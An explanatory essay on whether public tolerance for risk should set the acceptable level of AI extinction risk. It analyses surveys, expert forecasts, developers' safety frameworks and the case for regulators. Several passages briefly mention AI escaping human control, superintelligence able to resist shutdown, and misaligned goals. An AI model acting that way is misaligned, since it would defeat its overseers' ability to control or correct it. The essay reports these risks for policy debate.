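# Should the public's tolerance for risk decide how much AI extinction risk is acceptable?

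## What it means to set an acceptable level of extinction risk

Extinction risk is the probability that all humans die within a stated period. Many AI researchers believe that advanced AI could raise it. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) describes the two routes that experts worry about most, which are people turning very capable AI into weapons and people losing control of it. AI may also bring large gains, such as faster economic growth, new medicines and longer lives. Whoever decides how fast to develop AI accepts some chance of extinction in return for those gains, even if they never write that chance down.

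Much of that decision currently rests with the companies that build the most capable systems, and many of their own staff are uneasy about it. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of these companies wrote that AI could help create a far better future, but that there is a real risk its capabilities will outpace anyone's ability to understand or control them. They also wrote that competition pressures each company and country not to slow down alone, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing the work. Their statement gives no number for acceptable risk. But such tools are of little use without some view about when to use them, and that view has to include a judgement about how much chance of extinction is too much. One proposal is to let the public make this judgement by asking people how much extinction risk they would accept,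 combining the answers, and using the result in policy.

### Three questions that people confuse

People arguing about AI often mix up three questions: how large the risk is, how much risk people say they tolerate, and how much risk it is right to allow.

An acceptable level of extinction risk is the level that it would be right to allow. Forecasts estimate how large the risk is, and surveys can measure, with varying accuracy, people's stated tolerance, which is the highest risk they say they would accept for a given benefit or for none. Neither a forecast nor a survey settles on its own what is acceptable. A population might say it would tolerate a 5% risk and be wrong to do so, because it misunderstood the question or because much of the loss would fall on people who weren't asked. It might also refuse a one-in-a-billion risk that was well worth taking. Two governments that agree the risk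 is 1% can still disagree about whether to go ahead. They could also agree to stop at 1% but disagree about whether the risk has reached that limit.

Professional risk managers routinely separate deciding how much risk is acceptable from estimating how much risk there is. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual order. An organisation first sets its risk acceptance criteria, meaning how much risk it will accept and on what basis. It then analyses how likely and how severe the possible harms are, and finally compares the results with the criteria. In older industries the criteria are numbers. US aviation authorities want the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing to stay below one in a billion per flight-hour. The UK nuclear industry treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable,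 and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

AI developers mostly set capability thresholds rather than acceptable levels of risk. A capability threshold is a level of model performance that triggers particular safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues point out that these thresholds use capability as a stand-in for risk and do not express how likely or severe the harm would be. A developer can therefore follow its own safety framework fully without saying what chance of extinction it accepts. Some researchers want public input into the missing criteria for acceptable risk, for instance through panels of several kinds of stakeholder.

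### Three roles for a public figure

Suppose a careful survey found that the median adult would tolerate a 1-in-1,000 chance of extinction over the next twenty years in return for doubled incomes. What should a government do with this invented figure?

The government could treat the figure as a risk threshold, a numerical limit on risk above which an activity may not go ahead. If the best estimate of the risk were over that limit, at 1 in 500 for example, development would have to stop or change until the estimate fell below it, even if economists expected incomes to triple.

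An economist could instead use the public's tolerance for risk as a parameter in a model that weighs gains against risk. The economist would use the survey answers to work out how much extra income people want for each extra unit of risk, then calculate the best policy from that rate and the model's other inputs. The recommended level of risk might be well above or well below 1 in 1,000.

The figure could instead be one consideration among several. Ministers or regulators would weigh it alongside forecasts, legal duties and international competition, and could depart from it if they gave reasons.

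The objections to using public risk tolerance depend on its role. If it sets a binding limit, every fault in the survey passes into policy, and the majority's answer commits people who would have refused any risk. A binding limit also needs a reasonably firm estimate of the risk to compare it with. If public tolerance is a parameter in an economist's calculation, the answers are hard to interpret. Someone who answered "1 in 1,000" may have wanted to express alarm, or simply to name a very small number, but the economist has to read the answer as an exchange rate between income and survival. It is harder to object to a figure that officials merely consider, but it may achieve very little, since they can cite it when it suits them and ignore it otherwise. An argument against using public tolerance as a veto may not apply to using it as evidence, so it makes little sense to ask whether the public's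 answer should count without specifying its role.

### Putting a price on small risks

Economists have two ways to learn how much risk people will accept and in exchange for what. They can ask people in surveys, which gives stated preferences, or infer revealed preferences from what people do, such as taking a dangerous job for higher pay or spending more on a safer car. Many economists trust revealed preferences more, because a person who chooses a job has to live with the choice. But there has never been a market in extinction risk. A worker can avoid the dangers of a building site by taking an office job, but no job would protect them from extinction caused by AI. The direct evidence on how much extinction risk people will accept therefore consists almost entirely of stated preferences.

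The indirect route starts from ordinary dangers. The value of a statistical life is the money people give up for small cuts in their own risk of death, scaled up to one expected death avoided. Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying from some hazard, so that on average it will kill one of them. If each pays $1,000 to remove the hazard, the group pays $10 million to avoid one expected death, and its value of a statistical life is $10 million. Each person has paid for a tiny reduction in risk without putting a price on their own life or anybody else's.

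*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) uses a value of statistical life of about $10 million for the United States. At that value, a 40-year-old with 40 years left values each year of life at around $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. This sets the rate at which a growth model trades income for survival, without anyone having to answer a question about extinction.

There are two reasons to doubt that the rate at which people trade money for small risks of death also applies to extinction. First, the rate cannot simply be applied to large risks. Someone who pays $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk would, at the same rate, pay $1 million to remove a 1-in-10 risk, and most people do not have $1 million. Second, a roofer who takes extra pay for dangerous work expects family, friends and country to carry on after a fatal accident. Extinction would end those too, and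 wages do not reflect that loss.

### For how long, and in exchange for what?

A 1% limit on extinction risk is incomplete unless it specifies a period of time, as the limits in aviation and nuclear power do. If the yearly risk is *p* and stays constant, the chance of extinction within *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 1% a year for 40 years, this comes to about 33%, the one-in-three chance that Jones uses as an illustration. Accepting a 1% risk each year is therefore very different from accepting a 1% risk in total. The yearly risk from AI may not be constant, however, since most of the danger could fall in the few years when people first build systems that they cannot control.

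It is easy to lose track of the period a risk estimate covers. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes the head of alignment science at Anthropic, who in September 2026 put the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade". The essay later gives the same estimate as a chance of more than 10% by 2030. Spread evenly over ten years, a 10% risk is a little over 1% a year. Over the four or so years left until 2030, the yearly risk would be more than twice as high. Extinction kills everyone, so even at the ten-year rate, each person alive would face at least a 1% chance of dying each year, about a hundred times the level at which the UK nuclear industry calls a risk unacceptable.

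The benefit matters as much as the period. A person might accept a 1-in-1,000 risk for a technology that cures most cancers and refuse it for one that makes advertising slightly more effective, without being inconsistent. If a survey question leaves out the benefit, respondents may each imagine a different one. The question should also specify whether the risk is added to the dangers humanity already faces or includes them. AI developers often report marginal risk, the increase over some baseline, but they choose different baselines, such as human performance, their own previous model or a competitor's model. Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can rise unnoticed this way, because each new system looks only slightly worse than the last.

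### How large people think the risk is

Estimates of the chance of doom from AI current in 2026 range from near zero to near certainty. The figures that Scribner collected in September 2026 include 99.99% from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, around 20% from Elon Musk, and 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI. Yann LeCun, another pioneer, considers doom from AI much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. These estimates are not all of the same event, because some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. For example, Scribner reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives a 10% to 25% chance of a catastrophic outcome, while the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies prediction, reports his estimate as a 25% chance of extinction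 within a few decades. Hinton told CNN that anybody who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess". Others avoid numbers. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

Panels that define the event and the date give lower figures. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that its expert panel, surveyed in May and June 2026, put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population at 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The panel's figures for extinction should be no higher, and probably lower. The median forecast for the same event from four leading AI models was 0.01% for the next twelve months, 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by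 2100. Lengthening the period raised the models' median more than a thousandfold.

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models how likely AI is to cause the extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, with no time limit. The median answer was 10%. Kauk thinks the models probably echo what people have written, including published polls of experts, so their agreement adds little independent evidence. The question comes from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose median answer was 5% and whose mean was 16.2%. Many people still remember the 5% figure, but it is three years old and had critics from the start. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because, as he argued in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates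 Apocalyptic Risks*, questions framed this way promote the idea that AI is an existential threat.

The answer also depends on who is asked. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience at a Harvard event on AI existential risk gave a median answer near 50% to a slightly altered version of the question before the event began. People who attend such an event are presumably more worried about AI risk than most. By contrast, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned. This correlation could arise because learning about safety makes people more worried, or because worried people are more likely to read about it.

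Some specialists in other fields reject the high estimates of extinction risk. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) calls predictions that AI will soon kill everyone irresponsible. He argues that today's systems improve parts of their own machinery but come nowhere near a self-sustaining acceleration of intelligence. His argument addresses runaway self-improvement, but it is much weaker against the worry that people will use capable AI to make weapons. Another mathematician, Timothy Gowers (2026), does not know how worried to be, but he notes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives in expectation. That figure is the same whether the starting probability is 1% or 50%.

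This spread matters most for a binding limit, because whoever chose the forecast would in effect choose the policy. If the public set a ceiling of 1% for the rest of the century, it would rule out further development under Hinton's estimate, assuming he has this century in mind. The same ceiling might allow development under the expert panel's 5% estimate, depending on how much of that 5% is extinction rather than a lesser disaster.

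People who agree on the size of the risk can still disagree about who should set the limit, and how. Some hold that the public should decide, since the public will bear the risk. Others would leave the limit to expert regulators, who can study the hazard for years and have to answer for their decisions. Many economists would calculate it from human welfare, weighing what people stand to gain in income and health against what they would lose by dying. Others hold that nobody may impose a serious risk of death on people who have not consented to it, however large the total gain. Those who count the interests of future people object that any poll of the living leaves out the generations whose existence is at stake. Within each of these camps, people also disagree about whose judgement counts as informed and how to combine millions of different answers into one limit for everyone.

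## What people say they would accept

In the Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA), University of Queensland researchers asked 933 Australians about two trade-offs involving AI risk. Noetel (2026) reports in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* that 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and that even 50-year delays had majority support. Half would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

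Neither question measures tolerance directly, because people did not have to name the highest risk they would accept. The 80% who backed the delay preferred a 0.5% risk to a 5% risk. Someone who tolerates no risk would make the same choice, and so might someone who would accept a 3% risk for a good enough reason. The 1% question is more informative, because anyone who refused has a tolerance below 1% for those benefits, although it could be 0.9% or zero. If everyone who did not refuse would have accepted, the median tolerance for this bargain is close to 1%. Even a perfectly random sample of 933 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so "half" could be a small majority or a large minority.

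Noetel's article does not define "catastrophe". Its examples are biological weapons, nuclear strikes and threats that nobody has considered yet, all of which could kill a great many people without killing everyone. Since extinction is worse than nearly any other catastrophe, people who refused a 1% chance of catastrophe would presumably refuse a 1% chance of extinction too, and people who accepted the former might still refuse the latter. If anything, the survey overstates how much extinction risk Australians would tolerate.

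When SARA respondents had to choose, 72% wanted the government to put managing risks ahead of driving innovation, and 74% worried more about too little regulation than too much. Only 23% trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe. Nine in ten said that safeguards such as mandatory testing and independent audits would increase their trust. The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) dates the technical report to 26 November 2025, so all of these answers come from before 2026.

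### Where "4,000 times" comes from

Noetel based his title on another SARA result, that 94% of respondents expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. He puts the risk of dying on a commercial flight at 1 in 30 million, or about 150 deaths a year. He writes that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier by forecasters' estimates and 30,000 times riskier by AI experts' estimates. He compares the lower figure to five Dreamliner airliners crashing every day.

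A single flight and a century of AI development have no obvious unit in common, and the article does not spell out its calculation. The Dreamliner example shows that the unit is expected deaths per year, meaning the average number of deaths across possible futures, weighted by how likely each future is. Four thousand times 150 deaths is 600,000 deaths a year. Five crashes a day is 1,825 a year, which would also kill about 600,000 people, with about 330 on each plane.

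The forecasters Noetel cites put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at between 2% and 12%. A toll of 600,000 deaths a year adds up to 45 million over the 75 years to 2100. If the chance of catastrophe is 2%, a catastrophe would have to kill 2.25 billion people on average to produce that total, because 2% of 2.25 billion is 45 million. The higher multiple, if paired with the 12% estimate, implies an average of about 2.8 billion deaths.

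An average of two to three billion deaths is reasonable if catastrophes range from the death of a tenth of humanity up to extinction. But that average is an assumption, and the estimate of how much deadlier AI is than flying depends heavily on it. At a fixed 2% chance of catastrophe, AI would be about 1,400 times as deadly as flying if the catastrophe always killed a tenth of the world's eight billion people, and about 14,000 times as deadly if it always killed everyone.

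Comparing the risk to daily plane crashes also makes an unlikely disaster sound like a regular occurrence. Aviation deaths come from separate accidents, and society continues after each one. The 2% forecast implies a 2% chance that an AI catastrophe kills billions of people this century and a 98% chance that no such catastrophe happens. The expected number of deaths is the same as from the daily Dreamliner crashes, but people may reasonably feel differently about the two risks.

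If 600,000 of the world's eight billion people died from one cause each year, the average person's annual chance of dying from that cause would be about 1 in 13,000. That is roughly the risk of taking six flights a day, and it would fall just within the UK nuclear industry's 1-in-10,000 limit. Much of the gap in Noetel's title therefore comes from using one of the safest industries as the benchmark.

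Respondents also probably did not mean the aviation standard literally. Few passengers know the odds of dying on a flight, and "as safe as flying" may just mean "very safe". Taken literally, the standard would allow 150 expected deaths a year, or about 11,000 by 2100, which corresponds to about a 1.4 in a million chance of extinction over the same period. Yet only half of the respondents refused a 1% risk of catastrophe. If the same people answered both questions, more than four in ten expected aviation-level safety but did not refuse a risk at least several hundred times higher.

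These people may not have been confused, since they may have thought of ordinary AI products when they read about aviation, and then decided that longer lives and a stable climate justified more danger. But a government could not read the 94% as a limit on extinction risk. Noetel concludes that even the lowest expert estimate, 2%, far exceeds what the public will tolerate. That is true of the half who refused 1%, but the other half may have accepted 2%.

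### Worry and belief

Most polls about AI do not present respondents with a trade-off between risk and benefit. Many measure how worried people are, which is a poor guide to whether they would accept a risk, since a nervous passenger may still fly every week. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 38% of Americans were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and another 35% were somewhat concerned. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. Worry also varies with politics. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans.

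How strongly people feel about a harm depends only loosely on its size. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), 1,100 participants rated how positive or negative they found various things that AI might do within ten years. They rated AI supervising people's private lives slightly worse than AI that humans can no longer control, and criminals misusing AI worse than either. These ratings show what people dislike, but they don't show what probability of extinction people would accept.

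Other polls measure how likely people think a disaster is. In a poll of 3,008 registered US voters from May and June 2026, 27% said that AI was likely to cause human extinction (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). In Australia, Roy Morgan (2025) asked 1,413 adults by text message whether AI "presents a risk of human extinction in the next two decades". A quarter said yes, up from a fifth in 2023. Anyone who thinks the chance is above zero should say yes if they take the question literally, but many of the 75% who said no probably took it to be about a serious risk.

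Roy Morgan ran its poll in October 2025, weeks before the date of the SARA technical report. Three-quarters of Australians thought that AI posed no risk of extinction within twenty years, and half of them would have refused a 1% risk of catastrophe. These answers are compatible because people can think a risk is absent and still object to it if it were present.

Americans' estimates of AI extinction risk vary widely. In an older survey by Rethink Priorities, the most common estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 was about 1%, but the median was about 15%. The response format can also limit what people can express. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) reports a survey in which US voters and experts rated the likelihood of 18 AI risks on a slider from 0 to 100%, with markers every 20 points. Such a slider can record a belief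 that a risk is around 30%, but it could not show whether people accept a chance of one in a thousand or only one in a million, since both sit at the left edge.

Only 6% of voters in the poll Jain describes named AI as one of their two top issues, fewer than one might expect if half of Americans really believe that the chance of extinction is 15% or more. A quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to cause extinction but did not name it as a top issue. About 2% thought extinction likely and named AI, so most of the voters who named AI did not expect it to cause extinction.

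Jain's title implies that the quarter who did not rank AI highly do not care. They may have a high tolerance for extinction risk, or they may have given a dramatic answer they do not really believe. They may also put the cost of living and health care first because those problems affect them this month, or because they doubt any government would stop AI. We cannot tell which explanation is right from a list of two issues. The result does show that a survey answer about extinction can have little connection with how people vote, which is a reason to be cautious about using such answers to set policy.

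### Support for policies

Policy questions come closer to measuring tolerance, because a person who wants a law to restrict AI finds something about the present situation unacceptable. However, they rarely identify a level of risk. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, in which 64% of Americans said AI is developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. Eight in ten thought the government should prioritise both protecting workers and keeping AI under human control (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Most also called growing the economy highly important. Respondents rated each goal separately, so nobody had to say how much growth they would give up for more control.

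Polls on stricter measures have the same limitation. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), nearly three-quarters of US adults supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until safety is proven. The pause would never end if "proven" means that no risk remains, and if it means safe enough, the respondents did not say how safe that is. In a Data for Progress poll of more than 1,300 likely voters, reported by Common Dreams, more than two-thirds backed a proposal in Congress to halt advanced AI development until a new federal regulator sets rules. The proposal would also ban superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human thinking and can resist attempts to shut it down.

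The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) made voters choose between policies. They chose mandatory safety and security standards over every alternative, and having no regulation always lost. Voters in both parties also said that companies should build the most powerful systems only if people can shut them down and keep them under control. A regulator applying that condition would still have to decide how reliable the shutdown must be, since a switch that works 99% of the time might satisfy some of these voters and alarm others.

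### Trade-offs without numbers

A few polls do include a tradeoff. Quinnipiac asked whether companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slows AI development, and 86% said yes and 9% said no. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach that manages the risks, and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China.

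These results are weaker than they look, because a trade-off tests people only if they care about what they would lose. Most Americans already think AI is developing too fast, so they would see slower development as a second benefit of safety standards, not a sacrifice. Likewise, an Australian who doesn't want advanced AI gives up nothing by accepting SARA's ten-year delay. The 80% support may therefore reflect a lack of enthusiasm for AI as much as a willingness to make sacrifices to avoid a catastrophe. The Fox question is a better test, since few Americans want to fall behind China. But it sets one kind of danger against another, so a cautious person could choose either answer.

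The answer choices also affect the results. When Quinnipiac offered four choices about the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. In the Future of Life Institute's survey the year before, just under two-thirds had supported a pause. The difference is probably because many people who support a pause when asked about it alone would settle for a slowdown if they could choose one. Opinion may also have shifted between the surveys, but the worry people express in recent polls makes a shift towards leniency unlikely.

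| Source | Question | What it measures | What respondents would give up | Level of risk stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Concern about a threat to human survival | Worry | Nothing | None |
| CBS News | Worry that AI will harm people on its own | Worry | Nothing | None |
| Jain | Whether AI is likely to cause extinction | Belief | Nothing | None |
| Rethink Priorities | Chance of extinction from AI by 2100 | Belief | Nothing | Each person's own estimate |
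| Ortutay and Sanders | Whether AI is developing too fast | Policy support | Nothing | None |
| AI Policy Institute | Choice between policies | Policy support | The other policy | None |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Safety standards even if they slow AI | Trade-off | Faster development | None |
| Balara | Careful or rapid development | Trade-off | Speed against China, or caution | None |
| Noetel | Delay of ten years | Trade-off | Ten years of advanced AI | 5% falling to 0.5% |
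| Noetel | Climate solution and 20 more years of life | Trade-off | Those benefits, by refusing | 1% |

Only the two SARA questions combine a trade-off with a level of risk, but they concern catastrophe in general and fix the level in advance. No question in the table asks people for the highest extinction risk they would accept, or asks them to weigh extinction risk against economic growth, which is the trade-off that Jones's growth model requires.

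### Do the questions leave out the benefits?

People who favour faster development can object that most of these polls are one-sided. People are more likely to say no when a question mentions human extinction but leaves out cures for disease. A pollster could make the public seem to oppose surgery in the same way, by asking about deaths on the operating table without mentioning what the operations are for.

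The objection has some merit for questions about worry, but it assumes that people forget the benefits unless reminded, and many do not. CBS News found optimism about AI's scientific advances alongside fears about jobs, and YouGov found that many Americans expect big benefits even as their concern rises. Others have considered the benefits and doubt they will gain much. In the Quinnipiac poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, while 34% expected more good than harm.

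SARA's 1% question is the best available test, because it names two benefits that almost everybody wants. Half of the respondents still refused, although the offer was generous. A 40-year-old who expects to live for another 40 years would, by accepting, get a 99% chance of living for 60 more years instead. Even if the catastrophe would kill this person at once, accepting raises their expected remaining life from 40 years to 59.4. If they cared only about how long they would live, they should accept any risk up to one in three, even without counting the benefit to the climate.

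People who refuse such an offer at 1% are therefore not simply maximising their own years of life. Some may have doubted that AI would deliver the promised benefits. Others may have been thinking of their children, or may hold that nobody should gamble with billions of lives for any prize. Still others may treat "1%" and "10%" alike, as a real chance of disaster. It matters a great deal which explanation is right. A growth model could include concern for one's children by putting a higher value on survival, but it has no good way to include a principled refusal to gamble. People who merely doubted the benefits might change their answers once AI had cured a few diseases.

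Majority support for a 50-year delay is similarly puzzling. If this delay also cut the risk by 4.5 percentage points, it would add at most 1.8 years to the 40-year-old's life expectancy, and this person would probably die before advanced AI arrived. The people who support such a delay either expect little from AI in their own lifetimes or care about what happens to others after their own deaths.

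Naming large benefits does not eliminate the opposition, but it may reduce it. About half of the respondents did not refuse a 1% risk of catastrophe, which is more than one would guess from the share of people who tell pollsters they are worried. To measure the effect, researchers would have to offer one random group the 1% risk with the benefits and another the same risk with smaller benefits or none. They could also vary the risk between groups, using 0.01%, 0.1% and 5%, to see where support falls. That would show how tolerance varies across the population, whereas SARA tested only one level of risk.

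An economist would also want the survey to ask what risk people would accept for a higher income. The benefits in SARA were longer lives and a solution to climate change, while growth models mostly express the gains from AI as higher income. Someone who would accept a 1% risk for 20 more years of life might not accept it for twice the salary. Without a question about income, the economist has to guess how much money those 20 years are worth to the respondent, and the result then depends partly on that guess.

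## The public or expert regulators: who should set the limit

Even if the missing survey showed exactly how much extinction risk people would accept for higher incomes, a government would still have to choose between following the answer and leaving the limit to officials who specialize in the hazard. At present, AI developers set the limit rather than the public or regulators, mostly without stating a number.

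### The case for the public

The simplest democratic argument is that the people who bear a risk should decide whether to take it. A surgeon may know far more about an operation than the patient, but the patient decides whether relief from pain is worth a 2% chance of death. Extinction risk from AI falls on everybody, so everybody should have a say. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) extend this argument to policies meant to reduce the risk. They want citizens' assemblies to consider such policies first, and the policies to go ahead only with the approval of ordinary people, who "will be the ones who will bear this risk".

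Surgery is an imperfect comparison because a patient decides only for themselves, while a majority also decides for the people it outvotes. Still, a decision by the majority involves more of the people at risk than a decision by a company's board.

Another argument is that understanding neural networks gives an engineer no special authority on how much risk to accept. Technical knowledge is needed to estimate the chance that an AI system escapes human control, but whether that chance is acceptable is a value judgement. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) lists some of the judgements behind any limit: how much to value a human life, how much to value future generations, and how cautious to be when nobody knows the odds.

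Cremer and Kemp add that the experts who study human extinction hold unusual values. They argue that much of the field rests on transhumanism, the view that moving beyond our present biology would be valuable, and on the aim of maximising total wellbeing over the very long run. An influential definition of "existential risk" from this tradition covers both extinction and any permanent failure to reach an advanced stage of technology. Someone who accepts that definition would see a permanent halt to technological progress as a disaster comparable to extinction and might run a large risk to avoid it, but most people probably would not. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broad family of moral views that includes this kind of maximising.

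This criticism is a fair warning against letting a small group choose the limit, but it doesn't show that experts would choose a looser one. Unusual values could make a limit too strict as easily as too loose. Many of the people now asking for tools to slow AI down are experts who work for the companies building it.

### Watching what people do, or asking them

A government that wants to follow the public must first find out which risks the public accepts. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer this from people's behaviour. He compared the death rates of activities such as driving and flying with their benefits, and assumed that society had found a roughly acceptable balance by trial and error. He concluded that people accept risks about a thousand times higher from activities they choose than from activities others impose on them.

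In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues challenged the assumption that people accept the risks they live with. They asked 76 people to judge 30 activities and technologies, and the respondents thought many of the existing risks were too high. People may live with a risk because they have no alternative or don't know how large it is, so living with it is poor evidence that they accept it. In their book *Acceptable Risk* (1981), Fischhoff and another group of colleagues argued that people accept a risk only as part of an option they have compared with the alternatives. The same person could reasonably accept a 1% risk when every alternative is worse and refuse a 0.01% risk that is easy to avoid.

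For extinction risk, Fischhoff's position is stronger than Starr's. Someone who refuses to use AI faces the same chance of extinction as someone who uses it all day, so a follower of Starr can't infer from people's daily use of AI how much extinction risk they would tolerate. Even Starr's findings imply that the limit should be far stricter than for driving or skiing, because almost nobody chooses to run this risk.

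### Would the public decide well?

Cremer and Kemp also claim that democracies make better decisions than small elites. They cite work by Hong and Page, who showed in a mathematical model that a diverse group of problem-solvers can beat a more uniform group whose members are individually better. Cremer and Kemp point out that democracies prevent famines and make war less likely, and they expect voters to reject risks that could kill a large share of the electorate.

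The diversity result applies to problems with a correct answer, such as estimating how likely AI is to kill everyone. Deciding how much of that risk to accept may not be such a problem. So the result supports including more kinds of people in estimating the risk, which most people would leave to experts. The record on famine is encouraging, but it covers disasters that come with warnings and leave survivors to vote the government out. It is also unclear whether voters would reject a serious risk of catastrophe, since about half of the Australians in the SARA survey did not refuse a 1% chance of one when the benefits were large enough.

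Cremer and Kemp's stronger argument is about the danger of giving the public no say. The threat of nuclear war led the United States to give the president alone the power to launch an attack that could kill tens of millions, and to keep much of the subject secret. Cremer and Kemp fear that governments will treat extinction risk the same way, moving it out of ordinary politics and under the control of military and intelligence officials. Anyone who wants regulators to set the limit therefore has to specify which regulators would do it and who could see their reasoning.

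### What developers do now

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. No company stated its risk tolerance as a probability of a given harm. OpenAI counted a harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. xAI set its threshold for misuse at more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage. Neither said how likely such an outcome could be before the company would stop. Google DeepMind set no acceptance criteria for misalignment, the danger that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend, saying its thresholds there were still exploratory.

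No company documented how it set its risk tolerance, and nearly all scored zero for seeking outside guidance or public input on it. Companies may have revised these policies since, but in 2025 an outsider could not learn from them what chance of extinction any developer considered acceptable.

These companies also earn money from the systems whose risks they judge. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The statement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set averaged 1.54, the second-highest score. The proposal that companies alone should set the thresholds averaged −1.43, the lowest.

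Competition makes the conflict worse. Stelling and colleagues found that both OpenAI and Anthropic had reserved the right to consider competitors' practices. Under its policy, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer built a dangerous capability without equivalent ones, on the grounds that Anthropic's own contribution to the total risk would then be small. If every company followed this reasoning, the total risk could keep rising.

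The law has so far done little to change who sets the limit. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their safety policies and allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own policy. If a company's policy doesn't state an acceptable level of risk, the company can't be fined for exceeding one.

### The case for regulators

In most dangerous industries, government agencies set the limit on risk, without leaving it to companies or polling the public. CFG, a European think tank, found that in nuclear energy, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation, agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk after weighing a technology's advantages against its harms. Companies then have to show that their products are safe enough. Ziosi and colleagues note that in American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration, not airlines or manufacturers, decides how often catastrophic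 accidents may happen.

An agency can also be held accountable for its decision, unlike the median survey respondent, who doesn't have to explain why they said 1% and not 0.1%. The agency has to give reasons, courts and legislators can challenge them, and ministers can replace the people in charge.

Consistency is another advantage. Koessler and colleagues point out that an authority can express the dangers from cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same unit, such as expected deaths, and hold both to the same standard. Without a common standard, a country might spend heavily on removing a small risk while ignoring a larger one. Separate polls on separate hazards would probably not produce consistent limits. In the SARA survey, many of the people who expected AI to be as safe as flying must also have failed to reject a risk hundreds of times higher.

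Setting a limit also takes technical skill. US rules for rocket launches used to allow a risk of 30 in a million each from explosive debris, toxic release and blast. Officials later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which kept the total about the same. Survey respondents are unlikely to do this arithmetic. Someone who answers "one in a million" to three separate questions has accepted a total of three in a million, even if they didn't mean to.

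Regulators have been less consistent than this argument suggests. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the limits that Koessler and colleagues collected range from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year. A British body accepted a one-in-a-million annual chance of such an accident in the transport of dangerous substances, while a Swiss office considered a chance a thousand times lower, one in a billion, unacceptable for tunnels and fixed installations. Differences between the activities may explain part of the gap, but are unlikely to explain all of it.

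According to Koessler and colleagues, most regulators seem to have copied their risk limits from other industries or countries. Some looked at the risks people run in everyday activities such as driving, which is Starr's method, and few systematically compared costs and benefits. So the regulators' limits rest partly on public behaviour and have the weakness that Fischhoff identified. Regulators would have no limit to copy for extinction risk, because no earlier industry needed a licence for an activity that might kill everyone.

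Regulators of extinction risk are also harder to hold accountable. Aviation regulators learn from crashes, and the public can punish a regulator who allowed too many. After an extinction, no one would be left to investigate or to punish the regulator. The public could judge the regulator only by its reasoning beforehand, so the regulator would have to publish that reasoning.

### Limits that inform and limits that decide

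Koessler and colleagues call regulators "the most legitimate actors" to define risk thresholds. But they don't want anyone to apply these thresholds mechanically yet, because estimates of AI risk are too unreliable.

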